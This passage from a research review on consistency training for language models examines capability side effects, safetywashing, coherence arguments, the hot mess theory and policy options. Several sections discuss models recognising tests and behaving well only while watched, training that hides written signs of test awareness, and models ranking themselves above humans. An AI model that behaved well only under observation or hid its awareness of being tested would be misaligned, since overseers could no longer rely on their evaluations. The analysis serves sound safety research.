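ScPO can also entrench errors. If seven of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the eighth is right, the method trains the model to prefer the wrong answer, with a high weight of (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. The filter in step 2 keeps problems on which the model is confidently wrong, because it removes only those on which the model is unsure. The method worked here because popular answers were usually right. Across the datasets, an answer's share of the votes and its accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8.

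A stricter filter improves the training pairs but leaves fewer of them. Raising the required share of votes on MATH from 50% to 70% reduced the number of pairs from 1,800 to 700, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 17.4% to 14.8%. Only about a quarter of the original MATH problems produced a clear majority. Label-free training of this kind thus has the fewest pairs to train on for the problems a model finds hardest, where new ability would matter most.

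### What the safety methods do to general ability

ICM and ScPO are designed to make models better at tasks, whereas BCT, ACT and OPCT are designed only to make them safer. If consistency automatically made models more capable, those three safety methods should raise general scores too.

The table gives percentage scores before and after training. The MMLU figures come from Irpan and colleagues. Han and colleagues used GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (500 maths problems) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Gautam and colleagues averaged scores on three tests, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

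| Training against | Model | Test | Before | BCT | ACT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | – |
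| Jailbreaks | Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 65.9 | 65.9 | – | – |
| Jailbreaks | Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 81.4 | 82.7 | – | – |
| Jailbreaks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU | 90.3 | 85.4 | – | – |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 40.9 | 39.4 | – | 43.4 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | – | 88.6 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | – | 68.4 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 57.1 | 16.7 | – | 37.9 |
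| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | – | 59.2 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | – | 76.2 |
| Jailbreaks | gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 62.6 | 3.5 | – | 57.6 |
| Jailbreaks | gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | – | 88.4 |
| Jailbreaks | gpt-oss-20b | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | – | 62.1 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | Three-test average | 43.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 | – |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-4B | Three-test average | 63.7 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |
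| Sycophancy | Qwen3-8B | Three-test average | 67.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | Three-test average | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 27B | Three-test average | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | – |

The table gives little support to the worry. The largest gain is 2.5 points, on a test with only 198 questions and a margin of error of about 7 points. The MMLU gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points for the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models are more credible. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help a model attend to relevant ones, or that the training may simply prepare it for multiple-choice questions. They chose each method's settings partly by MMLU accuracy, which favours runs that kept or raised that score.

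The losses are much larger than the gains. The title of Han and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "minimal capability degradation", but Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500 after OPCT. The scores of gpt-oss-20b collapsed after BCT. It scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost its knowledge of science. The training set paired jailbreaks with refusals, and Han and colleagues report that BCT made this model refuse far too often. OPCT did less damage when the training targeted sycophancy, and gpt-oss-20b then stayed within about 7 points of its original scores.

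The three-test averages are less informative than they look. Gemma's scores match those from before training to three decimal places after every method, including AttCT and MLPCT, whether the training targeted jailbreaks or sycophancy. That is hard to explain if the researchers tested the retrained models. Gemma 3 27B also scored only 40% on GSM8K, far below the 64% that a much smaller Llama model reached after ScPO, so the set-up probably understated the models' abilities.

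### Why these tests could miss a gain

A more basic reason to expect flat scores is that BCT, ACT and OPCT train a model to answer a prompt that contains a cue the way it already answers the same prompt without the cue. Benchmark questions contain no cues, so the scores should stay the same if the training works perfectly. Any gain should appear on questions that contain cues.

Greater consistency does make a system more capable. After OPCT, models answered more questions correctly when a user had suggested a wrong answer, while their accuracy on plain questions barely changed. In one physics problem, a photon strikes an electron at rest and creates an electron and a positron, and the model must work out the photon's energy. The user wrongly says the answer is C. Nemotron-30B, an Nvidia model, originally answered C without any working. After BCT, it wrote down the right equations but still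 chose C. After OPCT, it solved them and got the correct answer, four times the rest energy of an electron. The researchers selected this single example, but it shows how resisting sycophancy can help a model use the ability it has. People often include guesses and opinions in their questions, so such a model may be more useful to them even if its benchmark scores haven't changed.

The tests would also miss most gains in reliability. With 500 questions, MATH-500 has a margin of error of about 2 to 4 points, so it could not detect an improvement in reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%. That improvement would more than double an agent's success rate over 100 steps. Han and colleagues also call their own capability tests narrow, since the tests leave out writing code, reasoning over long texts and conversation quality. Unchanged scores on these benchmarks are therefore good evidence against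 a large jump in knowledge or reasoning, but poor evidence against more dependable agents.

### When a safety score measures ability

An improvement on a test of honesty or consistency may partly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with both general capability and training computation. Developers could therefore engage in "safetywashing" by presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research should pursue goals on which progress can be measured separately from general capability.

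TruthfulQA scores can reflect general ability as well as honesty. A model needs factual knowledge to reject a common misconception, so a better-informed model should score higher even if it is no more honest. Wen and colleagues use the benchmark to test truthfulness, while Gautam and colleagues include it among their tests of general ability. Gautam and colleagues report scores for five models before training, and among these the correlation between TruthfulQA and school maths is 0.93. That is consistent with TruthfulQA partly measuring general ability, but five models are too few to establish a pattern, and problems with the set-up could have affected both scores.

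A correlation across models doesn't show that every method that raises a safety score also raises ability. Han and colleagues' sycophancy results let us check this directly for OPCT. Before OPCT, Qwen3-8B chose the user's wrong answer 16.5% of the time, and the cue accounted for 10.3 points of this, so the model chose the same wrong answer about 6.2% of the time without the cue. After OPCT, the total was 8.6% and the cue accounted for 2.5 points, which leaves 6.1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from resisting the user, not from making fewer ordinary errors. The other two models show the same pattern. A model that had only learned more facts would also have scored better on a test that reported only the total.

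### Would fewer plausible errors help safety research most?

Some alignment researchers accept that consistency will make models more capable and argue for pursuing it anyway. In early 2025, a debate began over "slop", meaning output that looks right but isn't. Researchers who want to reduce slop fear that developers will ask an AI system how to make its successors safe, receive a convincing plan that doesn't work, and follow it. This could happen even if the system has no hidden aims. One remedy they propose is a form of belief consistency, in which a model that knows something in one context uses it in every other context where it matters. They also want the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge and correct its mistakes instead of defending them.

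They expect such changes to speed up AI progress in general, but argue that safety research would gain more because its ideas are harder to test. An engineer can quickly test whether a new idea makes a model faster or more accurate, so plausible but useless ideas do little harm. A proposal for keeping a much more powerful system safe may fail only years later, or only once. Safety research therefore has more errors that nobody can test for, and these are the most likely to go uncorrected.

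Critics reply that a model that produces slop is just a model that doesn't work very well. They think the main obstacle to building dangerous AI is that models can't yet form a coherent and correct understanding of complicated subjects, and that reducing slop requires the same ability. One supporter imagined work that would bring useful safety abilities forward by three days for every day it brought dangerous ones forward. A critic put the ratio at one to one, in which case safety researchers might as well wait for the rest of the field to make the same progress. Critics also doubt that better advice would slow developers down, since some people are already sure, without any help from AI, that they know how to make advanced systems safe.

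Supporters answer that some errors are easier to notice than others. A model that does very well on everything people can easily test, then fails abruptly on harder tasks, can lead people to trust it too far. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 research questions correctly. On the other 40, one gives confident wrong answers and the other answers "I don't know." They have the same ability to find answers, but the second is much safer to rely on. This is a good reply to the claim that slop and weakness are the same thing, but it doesn't show that safety researchers would gain more than other AI researchers, because the second model would save both groups from following false leads.

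When the debate began, models still wrote mathematical proofs with hidden gaps, and supporters gave these as a main example of slop. That example is now outdated because AI systems produce major proofs that a computer can check. But the change supports their point about feedback, since a computer can reject a convincing mistake in a proof but not in most arguments about AI safety.

The three-to-one and one-to-one ratios are guesses, and the right figure probably depends on the method. OPCT made models less likely to rationalise a user's mistake but no better at plain questions, which is the kind of separation supporters hope for. ScPO directly raised accuracy in mathematics, so it fits the critics' description of ordinary capability research. ScPO could even make slop worse on subjects where a model's most common answer is wrong, because people would see fewer contradictions that could alert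 them to the error.

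## Whether consistent beliefs lead to coherent goals and agency

A more capable model is more useful to whoever directs it. A further worry is that consistency could increase a model's *agency*, its tendency to choose actions because they bring about certain outcomes, over many steps. The argument has five premises:

1. Training for consistency across many contexts favours one compact model of the world, including the system itself.
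2. A system with a model of itself can recognise when people are training or monitoring it.
3. Accurate beliefs that fit together make plans more likely to work.
4. Pressure for consistency spreads from beliefs to preferences.
5. A system with coherent preferences pursues goals.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, consistency would make a system better at pursuing aims it already has. If premises 4 and 5 are also true, consistency would give it aims, or turn loose inclinations into firm ones. Even if 4 and 5 are false, consistency could therefore add to the danger when a system gets bad aims from some other part of its training.

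### A compact model of itself

Pres and colleagues raise the worry about self-models as an objection to their own proposal to train for consistency. Suppose developers train a model to describe accurately how it reacts to 40 kinds of user on 50 subjects. It could store 2,000 separate descriptions, or it could store one general fact, such as "I back down when a user objects twice", and work out the descriptions from that. The general fact takes less space, so training may favour it. Pres and colleagues expect a model under enough of this pressure to represent what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it over time. Consistent behaviour doesn't strictly require such a representation, but training is more likely to favour one as the demands for consistency multiply.

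How much this matters depends on what the training requires. A model can satisfy BCT by ignoring the misleading cue, without knowing anything about itself. Training a model to describe its own behaviour comes much closer to requiring a self-model. Unfortunately, consistency between a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour would also help auditors most.

A self-model could let a system apply general knowledge to its own situation. A language model's training data includes a lot about how companies test AI systems, for instance by inventing a firm and giving the model access to its email. If the model also recognises that it is an AI system and that the inbox it has been given looks like such a test, it can behave well until the test is over. Pres and colleagues call this step *self-locating inference*. They worry that a model could achieve consistency through a coherent but unsafe policy,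 such as appearing aligned whenever someone is watching, though they don't consider agency harmful in itself.

Recent models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 already recognise many tests as tests, and there is no sign that consistency training caused this. If models gain this ability as they become more capable in general, consistency training may add little to it.

Pres and colleagues also reply that consistent models should be easier to oversee. A model that had learned to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive, so auditors would not need a long search to find it. They cite an experiment in which a misaligned model reported its misalignment. They also argue that deception is harder to sustain when a model's accounts of its behaviour must match its actions across many situations.

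This reply holds only if the training checks the model's accounts of what it did against independent records, since a false account can also be consistent. Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and they still want separate tests for deception and for awareness of being tested.

### Better plans, but for which goal?

Unified beliefs clearly help with planning. If an agent arranging a shipment schedules a truck on the assumption that the port is open on Sunday, and a crane on the assumption that it is closed, the plan fails because its parts rely on different beliefs. Removing the contradiction helps only if the agent settles on the correct belief about whether the port is open.

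Better beliefs help a system transport cargo equally well whether the cargo is medicine or stolen goods. They therefore make the system's aims matter more without determining them. Two imaginary systems show how independent beliefs and preferences can be.

The first is a forecaster that only outputs probabilities. It gives a 0.5 chance of rain, a 0.1 chance of a flood if it rains, and a 0.05 chance of rain and a flood together. These numbers fit together perfectly, and so do all its others. But the forecaster doesn't prefer a dry town to a flooded one, and it never chooses a forecast for the sake of its effects. Making its probabilities even more precise would not change that. (Some researchers want to build advanced AI along these lines.)

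The other is a trading agent that always prefers more money to less. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.3, so, like the bettor described earlier, it loses 30 cents whenever it buys a ticket that pays $1 on each side. It still tries to make money the next day, so its goal is stable even though its beliefs are inconsistent.

The trading agent also shows a limit of the standard argument that rational agents must have coherent probabilities. Losing 30 cents gives an agent a reason to change its probabilities only if it already wants money. The argument assumes a preference, so it can't explain how a system without preferences would acquire them.

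These cases show that coherent beliefs and firm goals can exist separately, but not that training will keep them separate. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will make models respect other kinds too, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow instructions in general. If it does, models might also become more consistent in their choices. Their consistency function could even score choices directly. A model would compare three outcomes in pairs, and the function would return −1 if the model's answers formed a cycle.

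There is little evidence on whether training a model to be consistent also makes its goals more coherent. BCT did little to stabilize models' preferences between two texts, which is weak evidence that it doesn't, though judging texts differs from preferring one outcome to another. None of the studies of BCT, ACT or OPCT described above measured a model's preferences over outcomes before and after training.

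### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence that consistent beliefs lead to coherent goals and agency comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

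To see whether one ranking could explain these choices, they fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. Because models sometimes change their answers, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

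Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. They also had fewer *preference cycles*, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and cycles became rarer as scores on the general knowledge test MMLU rose. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and they report some alarming values, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

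The link with MMLU is equally compatible with better beliefs making preferences more coherent and with size and training improving both separately. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, and the researchers did not change a model's beliefs to see how its preferences responded.

The choices are also limited evidence, because they are answers to a question and have no consequences for the model. The goalless forecaster could produce a neat ranking by predicting which outcome most people would pick. That is a weaker explanation for the rankings that put a model above humans, since most people presumably wouldn't choose them. Still, a model that ranks outcomes when asked may do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

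Averaging the results from both orders can also hide inconsistency. If a model always chooses the parrot when it is option A, but only 40% of the time when it is option B, the average is a 70% preference for the parrot. This appears in the fitted utilities as a mild preference, although much of it depends on the order of the options.

Even a low rate of cycles is compatible with fairly unsteady choices. Suppose a model prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. If the three utilities are evenly spaced and equally variable, it will prefer x to z about 99.5% of the time. The chance of a cycle in either direction is then

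0.9 × 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.995 ≈ 0.014.

The model's answers reverse one time in ten on two of the three comparisons, but only 1.4% of triples form a cycle. The models in the study are also old, and newer ones have had much more training on long tasks, where preferences might guide actions.

### A belief about oneself that spreads

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether changing one belief changes other behaviour. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self shape how a person reacts, what they notice and whether they try. They chose six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they fine-tuned models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events,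 such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief.

The researchers then gave ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they cope and why things happen to them. Each question had six replies, one for each belief, and the reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. Before training, models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it between 31% and 41% of the time. Training three of the models on neutral reactions did not produce the same shift. A gloomier or more cheerful tone can't fully explain the result, because when a model chose a reply with the right tone, it picked the exact belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone.

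The beliefs also changed what models did on unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" reactions had about as much factual knowledge as those trained on "capable" ones. But on questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They were also more likely to give up after someone told them an answer was wrong. Models trained on "worthless" reactions were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely than those trained on "worthy" ones to state a need of their own.

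This supports part of the worry, because a model's belief about itself affected whether it persisted and whether it asked for anything. The effect also depended on the training data consistently reflecting one belief, since replacing some of the reactions with ones written from a different belief weakened it more than replacing them with neutral ones. However, models trained to believe they were incapable became *less* persistent, so whether a unified self-image increases agency seems to depend on what that self-image is.

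Wu and colleagues did not reward models for agreeing with themselves, so this was not consistency training. The trained models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of open-ended questions, compared with 9% to 17% for models with emergent misalignment, and they still refused nearly all harmful requests. The shift on the questionnaire shrank to 44% to 88% of its original size when the models played a different role. Belief in being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour. The researchers use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses that matches the predictions of Beck's theory, and they make no claim about experience.

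### Money pumps

Suppose, though, that a system does end up with coherent preferences. The claim that it would then pursue goals draws on *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent with incoherent preferences will lose things it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from a research group on the future of AI, gives a simple example. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It holds an apple and will pay a cent for any swap it likes:

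- It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
- It pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
- It pays a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, so philosophers call it a *money pump*. According to the coherence arguments, an agent can avoid all such losses only by *maximising expected utility*. This means giving each outcome a value and choosing the action with the highest average value, where each outcome is weighted by how likely it is after that action. Many people are alarmed by the idea of an AI system that does this, because a very capable one would push hard toward whatever outcomes it valued.

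Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that maximising expected utility excludes no behaviour at all. Imagine a robot that only twitches on the floor. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the robot does earns the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility, but nobody would describe it as pursuing a goal in any worrying sense. The fruit trader might likewise value the whole round of swaps. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted the visit.

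Shah's point is about what the theorems prove. He still thinks developers will probably build systems that pursue goals, but for other reasons. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his logic but argues that he overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments, unlike mathematical theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. It questions in particular an assumption that the arguments need to establish *completeness*. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music might have no preference between them without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $10 a year for the lawyer should make her prefer law,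 and it might not. If advanced AI systems can have gaps like this in their preferences, they need not behave as if they maximised expected utility.

### A force of unknown strength

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can make some behaviour more likely. On her account, this depends on whether an agent's actual preferences conflict, which an observer may be unable to see. She compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple is happily sitting together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same now, but the second couple will probably settle the dispute and drive off.

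In her AI example, an assistant buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. Someone could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant wants only a good membership and more money for its user, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its designers have the same reason to change it, and a customer has the same reason to choose a different assistant.

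Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because conflicting preferences waste effort. A company that gets a new chief executive every week, each reversing the last one's plans, makes less progress toward any goal than a company with one plan. She also expects agents to keep roughly the preferences they began with. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is likely to settle on a figure such as twelve, and unlikely to end up with an unrelated goal such as wanting only to twitch.

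This is a reasonable reply to Shah, but it establishes only that the force exists, and Grace doesn't know how strong it is. Many human choices are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, for an agent to reform itself, it must notice the conflict, stand to lose enough to care, be able to change its own preferences, and see the loss as a reason to change them. The fruit trader could instead decide that its money was well spent, since it welcomed every swap. A deployed language model usually can't retrain itself, so most of the pressure would have to come from developers and competition.

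Most importantly, the force acts only on systems that already have something like preferences, so it is no reason to think the forecaster would acquire any.

Reinforcement learning may give models a reason to care about outcomes, which the coherence arguments leave out. When developers reward a model for completing tasks, a model that acts without making progress earns less reward than one that finishes them. This seems a more likely source of goals than consistent beliefs. BCT and ACT do not reward effects in the world, but they call for care with a model that has already learned to pursue outcomes. They might affect such a model differently because it would have preferences for the coherence force to act on.

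### Are capable models a "hot mess"?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that more capable systems will act more coherently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed instead that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, which he calls the *hot mess theory*. In a small survey, he asked some scientists to rank people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

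Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same tendency in models' mistakes. They had a model attempt each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose a coding agent's code passes a test in 80% of its attempts at a task. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%. An agent that fails the test every time has an error-incoherence of 0 because its results have no variance.

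They used this kind of score for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. For multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, they used a similar score based on probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models were recent when the research took place in summer 2025 but are now well behind the best.

The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions prompt longer reasoning, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. On science questions and SWE-bench, attempts of above-median length had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but about the same accuracy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts, but an agent often can't do this in the real world because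 it can't undo its actions.

Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general knowledge questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions stayed as erratic or became slightly more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

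Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still worry that people will train a system toward a badly chosen goal and that it will pursue that goal coherently.

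A critic on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers debate, argued that the measure can't support this forecast because it captures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but it almost never fails, so it could pursue a harmful plan very competently. The critic also argued that small models in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else, and that most of the experiments that varied model size showed errors becoming more consistent or staying the same as models grew.

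One of the researchers replied that the survey and the optimiser experiment both suggest the opposite about the effect of size. He also argued that what matters is how capable models fail when they fail, and that a hidden goal would show up as bias because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. The bias would appear only if the test included situations in which the model acts on the goal, so a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would not show it. The team accepted that calling the measure "incoherence" had caused confusion, and has reworded the paper and its summary. The summary now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

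Variance of this kind also differs from inconsistency of belief. Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts at one task, whereas belief consistency concerns how answers to different questions fit together. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and chooses between them at random will vary from one attempt to the next, although its probabilities are coherent. Another model might give the same contradictory answers to two wordings of a question on each of 30 attempts, with no variance. Variance also does not show that a system lacks a goal, since a poor archer aims at the same target every time but misses in different places.

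Some consistency training could make errors look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal. ScPO trains a model toward its most common answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%. Its error-incoherence, scored as in the coding example, is 40%. If training raises the share of wrong answers to 95%, error-incoherence falls to 5%, even though the model has no new goal.

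## How researchers weigh the benefits against the risks

Nobody yet knows whether more consistent beliefs would make a model pursue goals, but developers can already train for consistency and must decide whether to do so. Researchers have proposed or implied at least five policies, and each depends on a premise that its critics doubt.

### Train for consistency and test for deception

Pres and colleagues want developers to train for consistency and to test separately for deception, unplanned subgoals and *situational awareness*, a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, such as being in a test. They argue that seeing that two answers conflict is much easier than answering a hard question correctly, which takes expertise, and that a language model can do this checking with little compute. They also argue that the training needn't teach a model anything new, since it constrains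 behaviour the model can already produce.

Pres and colleagues suggest that consistency training could supply some of the tests. Suppose a model has a rule never to reveal a customer's address. Researchers ask it to write a prompt that would make it break the rule, then run that prompt on the same model. If the model reveals an address, it predicted its own weakness correctly and earns a reward. The developers can then train it to resist the prompt. Pres and colleagues do not test this scheme.

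Researchers who favor pushing AI systems toward more consistent beliefs don't consider the worry about self-models decisive, because they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee. Africa and Mani advise removing known faults first and testing again afterwards, which fits this policy well.

The policy depends on tests that can catch a dangerous model before its release. The models that most need such tests are also the most likely to recognise them, and BCT can remove the written remarks that show a model has recognised a test. Pres and colleagues warn that if people's ratings determine what counts as consistent, a model may learn to write explanations that merely sound plausible, so they want developers to use human feedback sparingly.

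The policy is also broad. Pres and colleagues count training a model on its own grades of its answers as consistency training, and note that developers use such methods to improve reasoning in general. A developer could therefore follow the policy while doing ordinary capability research.

### Make consistent models for research only

In 2026 a LessWrong user proposed "coherentization", an extra round of fine-tuning to counteract the side effects of reinforcement learning. Developers would write many versions of a prompt, such as "Alice and Bob are talking together" and "Bob and Alice are talking together", and train the model until its outputs or activations were similar for all of them. The user expected this to make the model's character more predictable and to help good behaviour generalise.

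The main argument was that if models' values are going to become consistent anyway, it would be safer for this to happen gradually, starting with models too weak to do much harm, so that people could notice early signs of danger. In the user's view, a current model seems like a collection of personas, and each kind of conversation brings out a different one. A future model might reflect on its conflicting values, reconcile them all at once and settle on a lethal set.

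One of the proposed rewordings, "Alice is talking with her friend", shows how easily such training could go wrong. It doesn't mention Bob, so a model that learned to treat it as equivalent to the other two would learn to ignore who Alice is talking with.

A commenter doubted that consistency training would affect anything beyond surface answers and suggested an experiment to test this. Researchers would train a small open model to have similar activations when a prompt is reworded, with no jailbreaks in the training data, and then check whether it had become harder to jailbreak. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses a similar loss, but Irpan and colleagues trained models on the kind of attack they wanted to stop, so their results don't show whether training without jailbreaks would also help.

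Another commenter was more worried about what would happen if the research succeeded. This person argued that future AI systems will be dangerous largely because they are coherent, so the research would let people study realistic examples of dangerous AI earlier but would also hasten dangerous AI. As a compromise, the commenter suggested using the method to build model organisms, but probably not to counter jailbreaks or emergent misalignment in models that the public will use.

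This compromise makes sense only if training produces the kind of consistency that makes an AI system dangerous. A model that ignores a user's hint about a multiple-choice question is more consistent, but no experiment has shown that it is closer to having a stable goal. If consistent answers and stable goals are unrelated, the compromise gives up a reduction in sycophancy without making AI systems safer, and the model organisms would also be poor stand-ins for the systems people fear.

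If they are related, the policy has a different problem, because a published method for building a coherent model organism can also be used to build a coherent product. If developers keep released models fragmented, the first unified model the public encounters may be a very capable one that became unified without anyone intending it, which is the outcome the original proposal was meant to prevent.

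### Measure consistency without training on it

Researchers can also use consistency purely as a test. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in a system that is better than they are. Even when people can't tell what the right answer is, they can often tell how two right answers must be related. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

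Researchers have tested consistency in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that was already superhuman. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to 0% once Black had played that move.

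Stronger play reduced these failures only slowly. When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. When they deliberately looked for failures, they found up to nine times as many as with random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models, though these are now old. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse.

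Later work extended the forecasting checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a rule that links four probabilities:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow, a 0.3 chance of a rail strike, a 0.8 chance of at least one of them and a 0.2 chance of both. The first two probabilities should have the same sum as the last two, but they add up to 0.9 and the last two to 1.0, so at least one forecast is wrong. Potash's tests are similar, and the best recent models did well on them. Fluri and colleagues had hoped that more complicated checks would keep exposing errors as models improved, but checks of this difficulty may soon stop exposing errors in the strongest models.

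Training a model to pass a consistency check can make the check useless much sooner than it would otherwise become. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the check flags half of the wrong answers but only 5% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it flags 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones, so about 71% of flagged answers are wrong. Of the 86 answers that pass, 10 are wrong, or about 12%. This makes the check a good guide to which answers need a second look. Now suppose that training teaches the model to pass almost every time without making it more accurate. About 20% of the answers that pass are then wrong, the same error rate as among all the model's answers.

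Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. This almost guarantees that the two answers agree, however bad the forecast is. The share of pairs that were off by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on Bayes' rule went from 30 of 51 sets of questions to 35, which is too small a change to mean much.

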